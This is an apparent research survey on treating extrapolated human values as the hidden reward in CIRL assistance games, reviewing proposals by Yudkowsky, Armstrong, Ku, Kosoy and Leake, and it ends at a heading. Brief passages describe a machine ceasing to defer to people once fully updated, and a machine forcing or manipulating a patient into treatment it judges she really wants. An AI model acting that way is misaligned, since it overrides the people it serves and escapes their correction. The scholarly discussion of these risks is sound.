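# Treating extrapolated human values as the hidden reward in an assistance game

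## Assistance games and extrapolated values

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first. The machine watches what the person does and helps with what it believes the goal to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful machine should serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which may differ from what they ask for today. Combining the two ideas makes these extrapolated wants the goal that the machine must discover. Proposals for doing so are scattered across papers and forum posts, and no published paper appears to work out the whole combination.

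Assistance games and extrapolated values both start from the difficulty of telling a machine what to do. In the standard toy example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. The designer wanted something sensible but failed to write it down. A designer can also write down exactly what she wants but want the wrong thing, because she has a fact wrong or hasn't thought the matter through. Assistance games address mistakes in writing down the goal, while extrapolation addresses mistakes in the goal itself.

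### The game

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that someone's recorded behavior would maximize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to align machines with people. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, the method assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them, but someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible does a poor job of teaching how to make it.

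Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is a game with these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take those actions in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. A single parameter θ fixes how much everything is worth, and it is static: it stays the same for the whole game.
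- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over the first state and the parameter. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value.

The game begins with an initial state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. They try to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either. The paper's reduction theorem implies that the robot only needs to remember the current state and its belief about θ.

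In the paper's example, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot first treats every θ as equally likely, and expects the person to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The person makes two staples. The robot now treats every θ between 0 and 1/3 as equally likely, and its best move is to act as if θ were the mean, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and the even mix is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

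A person who understands the robot can do better than choose the items she likes most. Suppose θ = 0.49 and the robot expects her to choose the largest immediate reward. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot will conclude only that θ is below one half and will produce 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will produce the even mix, which is worth 50, so she gains about 4 by giving up 0.02 at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach the robot.

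She can only do this because she knows that her θ is 0.49. In the definition, the reward parameters are "only observed by H", which means that the robot cannot see θ and that the human can, exactly and from the first move. Most discussion of CIRL has been about the robot's ignorance, but for extrapolated values the problem is the assumption that the human knows θ.

Later work has mostly kept the clause. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on risks from advanced AI, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case in a wider class of assistance games. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the same list of parts for a robot that helps to stack blocks, except that the human moves first within each step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the parameter change from round to round but still treats it as the human's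 private information. The number of candidate parameters has also grown. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), several earlier studies had around ten or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

### From an action to a belief

To learn from an action, the robot needs an observation model: the probability of each human action under each possible θ. Real people make mistakes, so the usual choice is to treat them as noisily rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, according to the formula

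P(aᴴ | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action if θ is the true parameter, and the sum runs over all the actions she could have taken. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action, or splits her choices evenly if several tie for best. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular random model of people in reward inference, where it is usually called Boltzmann rationality.

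The exponential has a principled justification. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the most random of them, which assumes nothing else about her, has exactly this form, with a smaller ε corresponding to a larger β.

Bayes' rule then turns the action into a new belief. If b(θ) is the robot's belief before it sees the action, its belief afterwards is

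b′(θ) = b(θ) P(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(aᴴ | s, θ′),

with the sum over every candidate θ′. A parameter gains belief if it made the action likelier than its rivals did.

How much one action can change the robot's beliefs depends as much on the observation model as on the person. In the block-stacking task, Lazarski and Fisac consider two target shapes at a point where the next block can go at the side or on top. For the first shape, only the side placement is right, while for the second, both are equally good. A person with very high β always places the block at the side if they want the first shape, and does so half the time if they want the second. A side placement therefore at most doubles the odds on the first shape, and raising β further does not help. If the robot initially gives the first shape a 25% probability, it ends at 40%, still favors the second, and builds the wrong shape. Hadfield-Menell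 and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated navigation task, where the robot did best when it expected an intermediate amount of noise. It learned nothing if it expected pure noise, and if it expected perfection, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

The noise in the formula covers one kind of error, in which a person has a reward but sometimes misses the option that serves it best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimize and does not, by itself, model learning. Under this formula, someone who reliably pursues the wrong thing appears to want it.

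### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced his proposal with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, though in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. To find it, a machine needs a procedure that takes in knowledge of Fred's mind and whatever else the machine knows, and returns what Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic" and describes its inner workings as "something complicated".

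In the boxes example, the decision differs from the volition because of one missing fact. In the full definition, our coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish under four conditions, each of which Yudkowsky explains.

*If we knew more.* This is the case of the boxes.

The condition "if we thought faster" covers thinking better as well as thinking more quickly. Suppose Fred plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, he would see a much simpler way and prefer it.

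Yudkowsky defines a person's volition partly by what they would want if they were more the person they wished to be. In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

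*If we had grown up farther together.* People form their values among other people, so the procedure should not extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

Under further clauses, the machine should act where these extrapolations converge and where people's wishes agree, and it should use a procedure that people would endorse. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies that people are to know everything the AI knows, weigh all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. It also reserves the target for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a machine on something so complicated.

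Yudkowsky offers three terms, which he admits are ad hoc, for ways an extrapolation can go badly. **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated volition incomprehensible.

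The word "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition refers to humankind as a whole, while CIRL has only one human. Yudkowsky argued against starting from separate individual volitions because doing so would permanently fix the rules for how they interact. Combining the two ideas still has to begin with one person, since nobody can merge people's extrapolated values without first having some idea of how to learn them.

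### What each is missing

CIRL gives the machine a way to learn the reward but assumes that the human already knows it. Fred's case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine knows where the diamond is and considers two hypotheses: that Fred values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, or the reverse. It assigns 90% probability to the first and sets β at 2. In the game, the human sees the state of the world as well as θ, so the machine can explain Fred's request for box A as a slip but not as a wrong guess about where the diamond is. By the formula, Fred is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to ask for box A if he prefers empty boxes than if he prefers diamonds. After one request, the machine's probability that he prefers diamonds falls to 55%, and after a second it falls to 14%.

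Modeling Fred's guess would fix that case, since he at least knows that he likes diamonds. It would not help with the Fred who wants to kill Steve, because his mistake is in what he wants. Hadfield-Menell conceded something close to this on AXRP. He said that θ could stand for a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, but that its link to behavior might then be incredibly complicated, and that it may no longer be reasonable to assume the human observes θ. If θ instead stands for how someone feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behavior fit better, but the assumption that θ is static is wrong.

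Extrapolated volition has the opposite gap. It specifies a target that allows for Fred's errors but gives no rule for learning that target. Yudkowsky says his own essay "doesn't say how to do it". But when asked how a machine would extrapolate anyone, he answered that it would model each mind in as much detail as necessary. He said the aim was to pose the problem so that approximating the answer becomes a question of fact, which ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle. An assistance game is a setting for that kind of reasoning about an unknown fact.

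Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has compared the two frameworks and sees both as a sort of poetry about what we want, with extrapolated values written in English and assistance games in mathematics. In his view, neither tells anyone how to build the machine. Hadfield-Menell similarly calls assistance games mainly an analytical tool, with no direct recipe for implementation.

Combining assistance games with extrapolated values also leaves some objections unanswered. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a machine uncertain about a person's utility function still assumes that she has one, and if her values are truly incommensurable, she doesn't. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, worries about the gap between what people choose and what they "really" want. She imagines a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear of pain, though it would serve her overall good. A machine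 that satisfies preferences over whole future lives might infer that the patient really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into it. Extrapolation widens this gap because it gives the machine a principled reason to treat the patient's refusal as a mistake.

### The combination in symbols

Neither Yudkowsky nor the CIRL paper writes the combination down, so the notation here is new. Let z be the person's present psychology: her actual beliefs, desires and habits at a stated time, including her views about her own desires. Let E be the extrapolation procedure, Yudkowsky's "dynamic", which takes a psychology and returns the values that the person would hold after idealized learning and reflection. Her extrapolated values are then

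θ* = E(z),

and the combined proposal keeps the CIRL game but replaces the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) with R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ*). For Fred, z includes the belief that the diamond is in box A and the wish to see Steve dead, and E(z) should contain neither.

An assistance game assumes that the human observes the reward parameter and the machine does not. Replacing that parameter with Fred's extrapolated values, E(z), violates this assumption, because Fred acts from z and neither he nor the machine can observe E(z).

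## Defining the extrapolated parameter: the choices and the proposals

The formula θ* = E(z) names the extrapolation procedure E without defining it. Two people could agree on every fact about Fred's brain and still disagree about his extrapolated values, because one would give him a week to think and the other a thousand years. A machine can't learn θ* until its builders settle such matters. Several researchers have tried to define E or something close to it, some in a few paragraphs and one in working code.

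### Choices that fix E

Someone has to decide whose values to extrapolate. CIRL has only one human, but a machine powerful enough to affect everybody should probably not serve just one person. Most of the proposals extrapolate people separately and then combine the results. The obvious way to combine them is to weight each person's utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) by the intensity of her preferences and add them all up. Armstrong, in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, points out that many of people's preferences concern how other people behave and what they experience. A simple sum would therefore give a woman who wants everyone to share her religion a say in her neighbors' lives as well as her own.

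E also needs a base time, because people change. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, discussed below, takes a person's preferences at or around a single moment. A window that is too short picks up passing urges, and one that is too long leaves room for drift and manipulation. The choice of base time also matters because CIRL assumes that the reward parameter is static. If the builders fix the base time at some t₀ before the machine starts, then θ* = E(z at t₀) is static, however much the person changes afterwards. If the base time moves along with the game, the parameter at step t is E(z at t), and a machine that influences her psychology also influences the goal it is trying to learn. The drawback of a fixed base time is that a good reason she discovers ten years later counts only if E would have led her to it anyway.

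E can also idealize the person in different ways. It can give her more facts, more time to reflect, or fewer errors in reasoning, or it can keep only the desires that fit her higher-order preferences (her preferences about her own preferences). These don't always give the same result. A man who is afraid of flying and wishes he weren't may already know the accident statistics, so more facts would change nothing, while a rule that follows his higher-order preferences would remove the fear. The idealizations can also conflict. Suppose a woman is loyal to her family and doesn't want to argue herself out of it. If E gives her a thousand years to reflect, she might do so anyway, but if E makes only the changes she would approve of now, she stays loyal.

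The last choice is what E should output. The reward function in CIRL needs a single θ, but reflection might not lead to just one. Suppose a man could end up with either of two utility functions. Under U₁, a quiet life is worth 1 and a busy life 0. Under U₂, it's the other way round. A mixed life is worth 0.6 under both. If E returns the set {U₁, U₂}, the machine still needs a rule for acting on it. Averaging favors the mixed life, at 0.6 against 0.5 for the others. But the result depends on the scale of each function. Multiplying U₂ by ten doesn't change which choices maximize it, but the averages become 0.5 for the quiet life, 5 for the busy one and 3.3 for the mixed one, so averaging now favors the busy life. A machine that ranks options by their worst score would pick the mixed life in both cases.

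Returning a probability distribution instead of a set doesn't avoid this problem. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent whose true utility function depends on a quantum coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed. The function is U₁ if the coin came up heads and U₂ if tails. Since the agent can never find out which, it acts exactly as if it had the single utility function 0.5 U₁ + 0.5 U₂. So if a person's reflection really could go either way, a distribution over the results amounts to an average and has the same problem of scale. The machine's uncertainty about a definite θ* is different, because evidence can reduce it.

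### A utility function that depends on the world

Yudkowsky's *Ideal target* (last edited February 2017) gives the most abstract definition. It starts from a meta-utility function, ΔU, which assigns different ordinary utility functions to different possible worlds. The "ideal target" is the utility function that ΔU assigns to the actual world. In his example, chocolate is worth €8 in worlds where the sky is blue and €5 in worlds where it isn't. The sky is blue in the actual world, so chocolate is worth €8 under the ideal target. A machine that had never seen the sky, and assigned equal probability to blue and not-blue, would value chocolate at €6.50 until it looked.

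An agent like this has a reason to investigate. In an example from Arbital, cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. Suppose that pie is worth €9 in either case and that the agent considers both histories equally likely. Without more evidence, the agent values cake and pie equally, at €9. If it could find out who shot whom before choosing, it would eat pie if Oswald shot Kennedy and cake if Kennedy shot Oswald, for an average of €9.50. A reliable history book is therefore worth up to 50 cents to it.

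In an assistance game, each θ describes one way the world could be, and the person's actions are evidence about which one is actual. To express extrapolated volition in this form, let z(w) be the person's psychology in world w, and let ΔU assign the utility function E(z(w)) to that world. The ideal target is then E applied to her actual psychology. This rule can be much shorter than the values it picks out, just as "whatever is in her will" is shorter than the will. But the rule depends on E, which the framework doesn't specify. In 2017, extrapolated volition was still only an informal suggestion for defining E, and critics had quickly rejected every formal candidate.

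Yudkowsky gives a second wording, in which the ideal target is the expected utility function after the machine has updated on all the evidence it could possibly get. The two wordings agree for the color of the sky but not for the coin in the sealed box. If the coin came up heads, the first wording gives U₁ and the second gives the average. Extrapolated values could be more like the coin, because what someone would conclude after a thousand years of thought may depend on details of her brain that no instrument ever records. In that case, even an ideal machine can only reach the average. The second wording also leads to the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned everything it can has no reason to keep deferring to people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes that argument as a reply to the Berkeley group behind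 assistance games.

### Building a utility function out of partial preferences

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to specify what goes into E and how to combine it. He had co-written a proof that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her behavior without assuming something about her rationality, so he looked for preferences in people's mental models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes his basic unit, the partial preference. For example, someone going to the movies imagines going with a friend or alone, and prefers going with the friend. Her mental model contains the movie, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else.

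His procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Find the partial preferences in the person's mental models, and how strong each one is.
2. Work out what the models are about, by checking which variables in her brain predict which variables in the world.
3. Fill the gaps with what he calls one-step hypotheticals. These are short questions that she could answer without a long story that might sway her.
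4. Group similar preferences and generalize each group until it ranks all possible worlds on its own narrow criterion. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in general.
5. Put the results on a common scale, weight them and add them up.
6. Use her meta-preferences, Armstrong's name for higher-order preferences, to raise or lower the weights.

In simplified notation, the result is U = Σ wᵢUᵢ, where each Uᵢ is a generalized preference and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a man's fear of flying counts 3 against a trip and his wish to see his sister counts 2 in favor. The trip scores −1, so he should stay home. If a meta-preference against the fear halves its weight, the trip scores +0.5 and he should go. Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately. He thinks they are more fragile and suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum so that none loses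 too much. A plain sum might sacrifice one for the sake of the rest.

Armstrong's procedure imposes only one idealization from outside, the correction of factual errors. For example, someone may want to date a particular person because he thinks it will make him happy and respected. If he is wrong, the procedure drops his wish for the date but keeps his wish to be happy and respected. Any other idealization depends on the person's own meta-preferences. Armstrong accepts that a selfish or bigoted person therefore gets a selfish or bigoted utility function. Yudkowsky excludes Fred's plan to kill Steve, but under Armstrong's rules it is a borderline case. Fred's hope to hate nobody lowers the weight of his hatred, but a weak meta-preference need not override a strong desire, so the result depends on the weights.

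Armstrong deliberately avoids reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's preferences and meta-preferences have adjusted to fit one another. He told the Future of Life Institute that this state is easy to reach with very simple preferences, or by caring about nothing, so a procedure that aims for it risks throwing away things people value. If many different minds end up in the same equilibrium, he sees that as a sign that the procedure has discarded much of what distinguished them, whereas Yudkowsky hoped for convergence.

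The fourth step in the procedure seems the weakest. Someone may value good conscious experiences without knowing how to tell which physical systems have them. Turning that value into a ranking of all possible worlds requires solving a philosophical problem, which a program that groups similar preferences won't do. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, though he placed the difficulty in the second step, working out what the person's concepts refer to. Another commenter observed that the procedure leaves no separate "actual preferences" against which a machine could check its answer. Armstrong agrees, and says he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one. An assistance game can still use such a function, because as long as the rules of construction are definite, there is a fact about what they produce for a given person,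 and a machine can be right or wrong about it.

Armstrong also argues that a rough estimate might be good enough. A machine might reason that human contact sometimes hurts, that people dislike pain, and that it should therefore end all human contact. We can see that almost nobody's preferences would add up to total loneliness, and a very intelligent machine should see it too. Its estimate of the utility function could be wrong in many details and still rule out disasters of this kind. The argument depends on the machine doing the estimating itself. If a separate program computed a utility function and handed it over as finished, the machine's intelligence would not protect against mistakes in it. An assistance game meets this condition because the machine treats the utility function as something it might be wrong about. Armstrong put the chance that his route leads to a safe AI at a little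 over 10%.

### Improving a brain's own decisions

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is the most formal of the proposals. It is written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku (2019) assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program then has to derive values from physical brain states.

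The program begins by finding the decision algorithm that a brain implements. To match the algorithm's beliefs and preferences to the brain's neurons, it needs a translation between them. Translating a brain state and then running the algorithm must give the same decision as running the brain and then translating the result. Many translations might pass that test, so Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), adds criteria for choosing among them. The algorithm should compress the brain's behavior well, its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, it should pursue its goals sensibly, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible.

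The algorithm makes ordinary decisions about what to do and higher-order decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one it would reach if it made these decisions better "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, including changes caused by noise, bias or mere association.

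At first, Ku tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but decided that brains are too messy for this. The final version simulates every way in which the person could continue and combines the utility functions that these continuations end up with. A continuation gets more weight if it follows the person's higher-order standards well, if it remains recognizably the same agent, and if it is likely. To see how this works, suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. (The multiplication is an assumption made here for illustration.) Consider three continuations of Fred:

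| Continuation | Follows his standards | Same agent | Likelihood | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reasons his way out of hating Steve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 68% |
| He broods and hates Steve more | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30% |
| A stroke leaves him placid and forgiving | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

The Fred who changes his mind gets the most weight, although the brooding Fred is twice as likely. The Fred who becomes forgiving after a stroke gets very little weight, because his new attitude has little to do with the man he was. But the brooding Fred still has 30% of the weight, so some hatred could remain in the result.

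One commenter doubted that anyone can separate a person from their distortions, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste, and much of what makes people different looks like distortion. Ku replied that a standard someone holds does not become a distortion just because their other standards overrule it. Ku expects different people to end up with partly different values. MetaEthical.AI is officially neutral about what people's higher-order standards are, though Ku suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, which Armstrong wanted to avoid.

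Ku's first version only ranks outcomes from best to worst, which is not enough for an assistance game. CIRL maximizes expected reward, so it needs a number for each outcome. If A ranks above B and B above C, the ranking doesn't determine whether the machine should prefer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C, and almost every real decision is a gamble of some kind. When a reader raised this problem, Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

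Hardly any of the code can run on a real brain. According to Ku, only a measure of complexity is uncomputable in principle, and an approximation could replace it, but the running time may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the simpler ones. As of July 2026, the latest post about MetaEthical.AI on Ku's forum page was a talk from 2021.

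### Reading goals off the people who built the machine

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), relies on her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism. The theory is meant to let a machine work out which programs (here including people) are running in a given universe, which of them are agents, and what those agents are trying to achieve.

The machine first looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have prevented the machine from existing. Precursors include the programmers, many other people, and perhaps some animals. The test can fail when a hypothesis about the universe explicitly includes the fact that the programmers built the machine, because supposing that they didn't then contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests testing less specific versions of the hypothesis in such cases.

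Next, the machine sorts the precursors. A machine that prefers simple explanations might believe it is in a simulation run by someone hostile, and treat that person as its creator. Kosoy proposes that the machine discard any hypothesis containing such a precursor. It then picks out the humans, perhaps using a rough model of the human brain. In a later refinement, it looks for its user, the precursor with the closest causal connection to its inputs and outputs.

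Finally, the machine infers what these people want and helps them get it. It looks for a simple utility function that the person's behavior serves well. Suppose Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. The machine chooses "take red things" over "take an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" because both fit her behavior but the first is far simpler. It can also estimate how capable Alice is. The fewer alternative behaviors would serve the function better than hers, the more capable it judges her to be.

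PreDCA infers the goals people already have, so in the terms used here it estimates θ rather than θ*. Summaries sometimes speak of "extrapolating" the user's utility function, but they are describing this inference. PreDCA corrects some mistakes because its inference allows for people pursuing their goals imperfectly. It may also handle Fred's boxes. The behavior it tries to explain includes what Fred would do if he had different information, and if somebody showed him the diamond in box B, he would ask for box B. A utility function based on diamonds explains this better than one based on box A. But Fred's plan to kill Steve is deliberate and may be competent, so a function that fits Fred's behavior will probably rank Steve's death highly. Fred's hope to become someone who hates nobody counts only as far as it affects what he does.

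Its treatment of time is still useful for the combined proposal because the machine counts only goals that people had before it existed, so changing people's minds afterwards cannot change its goal. Kosoy lists three main worries: that her definition of a precursor has gaps, that nobody knows how to build the classifier, and that a machine confident in its answer would defer to its users only as far as their inferred goals require.

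### Letting a simulated person think it over

The remaining proposals define E by pointing to a person who reflects. The machine's goal is whatever that person would conclude, so the builders don't have to describe good reflection themselves. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that such approaches amount to putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a room for 500 years, or doing a virtual version of that, and hoping for a good result.

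Paul Christiano's indirect normativity (2012) is an early example, which Ku compares with MetaEthical.AI in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). By Ku's account, Christiano extrapolates by simulating the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go insane in such strange circumstances, or gradually come to hold different values. Ku would rather extrapolate only the person's capacity for moral reasoning. But this requires a correct theory of good moral reasoning, and a questioner preferred Christiano's approach because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. If Ku's theory is wrong, E contains the mistake from the start, whereas a simulated person could notice a mistake and reconsider.

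Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), is more detailed. Leake took inspiration from PreDCA but doubted that its mathematics would capture the part of a mind whose goals we want a machine to pursue. The procedure starts with one real event, in which the machine generates a large file of random text, sends it to the user, and does nothing else until she replies. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back another file with her answer.

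The machine's goal then depends on what she would have answered if the file had contained something else. The first imagined file might ask for a utility function that represents human values. Whatever she would have written after a day becomes the next imagined file, with a request to improve on it, and so on. If f(x) is the answer she would give to file x, the sequence is

a₁ = f(question), a₂ = f(a₁), a₃ = f(a₂), …

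It ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase that means she is finished. The mathematics that follows the phrase is θ*.

Ten thousand steps would amount to about 27 years of thought, but no one in the sequence ages or gets tired. Each step begins with the same woman on the same morning, and she remembers nothing of the earlier steps except what the file tells her. This limits the slow change that Ku worries about in simulated people, though a persuasive mistake could still spread from file to file. She might also never write the phrase, in which case this E returns nothing. Leake describes variations with many people, branching sequences, and imagined access to enormous computing power. In another version, the machine consults such a sequence for every decision instead of obtaining a complete utility function. The machine doesn't have to simulate any of this in full. It can guess what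 she would say, as long as it tries to guess correctly. This may be an advantage, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be someone whose welfare matters.

QACI relies on one person's judgment on one day instead of a theory of reflection. It idealizes her only by giving her more time and computing power, and she decides everything else, including what counts as an error. She could end the sequence by writing down a refined version of PreDCA.

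### Live people and snapshots

In CIRL, the human has to be present and act, but most definitions of E require only information about her. If the machine had a good enough record of her brain, she could leave after the first move, or never play at all, and θ* would stay the same. Kosoy's and Leake's proposals do require a live person at the start, Kosoy's so that the machine can identify its user, and Leake's so that the imagined days can be based on a real one.

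| Proposal | Psychology used as input | What E improves | Live human or snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, for comparison | None; the human already knows θ | Nothing | Live human throughout |
| Extrapolated volition as a meta-utility function | Humankind; no base time specified | Knowledge, thinking, and closeness to who people wish to be | Snapshot |
| Armstrong's synthesis | One person, around a chosen moment | Factual beliefs, and weights according to her own meta-preferences | Snapshot in principle; Armstrong also allows a version that keeps learning from a live person |
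| MetaEthical.AI | All adult brains in the world model | Higher-order decisions | Snapshot |
| PreDCA | The user or other human precursors, before the machine exists | Only imperfect pursuit of existing goals | Live user for identification; goals come from the past |
| Indirect normativity | A whole simulated person | Time to deliberate | Snapshot |
| QACI | One user, on one day before the machine starts work | Time to deliberate, and computing power in some versions | Live user for one day, then imagined repetitions of it |

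## Rewriting the game when the human does not know the reward

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ perfectly, but under any of the proposed versions of E, she doesn't know θ*. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, has treated the assumption of perfect knowledge as a simplification. In conference slides, Russell (2017) put quotation marks around "knows" when he wrote that the human knows the value function. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that she knows it "in the basic version" of the game. But the simplification is hard to drop, because the main mathematical result about CIRL depends on it.

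### The reduction theorem

Planning for two cooperating players who see different things is hard because each must act without knowing what the other has seen. The general model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the players share a reward and each receives private observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that these problems are NEXP-complete with as few as two players, even when the game has a fixed end, so no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time. With only one player, the problem is a POMDP, which is still difficult but much easier.

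Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP. A game with |S| world states and |Θ| possible reward parameters becomes a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward.

The proof imagines a coordinator who sees only what both players see. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the human a rule with an action for every θ rather than a single action. In the paperclip game, this could be the earlier rule with cutoffs at 1/3 and 2/3. If she then makes two staples, the coordinator learns that θ is below 1/3.

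This works because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. In a general Dec-POMDP, private observations accumulate, and the coordinator has to consider every record each player might have. If each player privately sees one of ten signals at every step, then after five steps each has 10⁵ possible records, which makes 10¹⁰ possible pairs. In a CIRL game with ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has only ten possibilities to consider, because the human received all her private information at the start.

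The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve. With three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. The theorem also assumes that someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Letting the human observe her own psychology

There is a simple way to fit extrapolated values into this theorem. No published source appears to spell it out, but the derivation is short. Let Z be the set of psychologies that the person might have at the base time. Replace Θ with Z, and define a new reward function

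R′(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; z) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; E(z)).

Only the human observes z, but both players know the prior over z and the first state of the world. Since the base time is fixed, z stays the same throughout the game. The new game therefore meets the definition of CIRL, and the theorem gives a POMDP with |S| · |Z| hidden states.

We can shrink the POMDP further. Suppose several psychologies lead to the same θ*, and under some optimal policy the human acts differently depending on which of them she has. She could instead pick one of them at random, according to their prior probabilities, and follow the policy for that one. The machine would see the same actions with the same frequencies, and the expected reward would be the same. So there is always an optimal policy under which she acts on θ* alone, and the number of hidden states falls to |S| times the number of possible extrapolated values.

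The substitution therefore creates no formal problem. But the optimal human in this game uses her present wants only as the input to E. She has to compute E(z) before her first move, even if E stands for a thousand years of reflection. Game theory permits this because it sets no limit on how much a player can calculate. If she observes z and knows the procedure E, she counts as knowing E(z). Real people can't calculate without limit. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that the human policy is "not arbitrary or controllable", because biology, training and upbringing limit it.

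People may also fail to observe z, but the game only requires that their actions depend on it. Fred misreads his own psychology when he believes he wants Steve dead for the sake of public safety. His actions still depend on z, but the problem is that they depend on it in the wrong way.

The paperclip game shows what goes wrong if the robot ignores this. Suppose a woman currently values a paperclip at 0.2 and a staple at 0.8, but would reverse these values if she thought about how staples damage her papers. Her θ* is therefore 0.8. She makes two staples, although an ideal player with her psychology would make two paperclips. A robot that expects ideal play concludes that her θ* is below 1/3 and makes 90 staples. By her extrapolated values, these are worth 18, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 72.

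### Predicting what she will actually do

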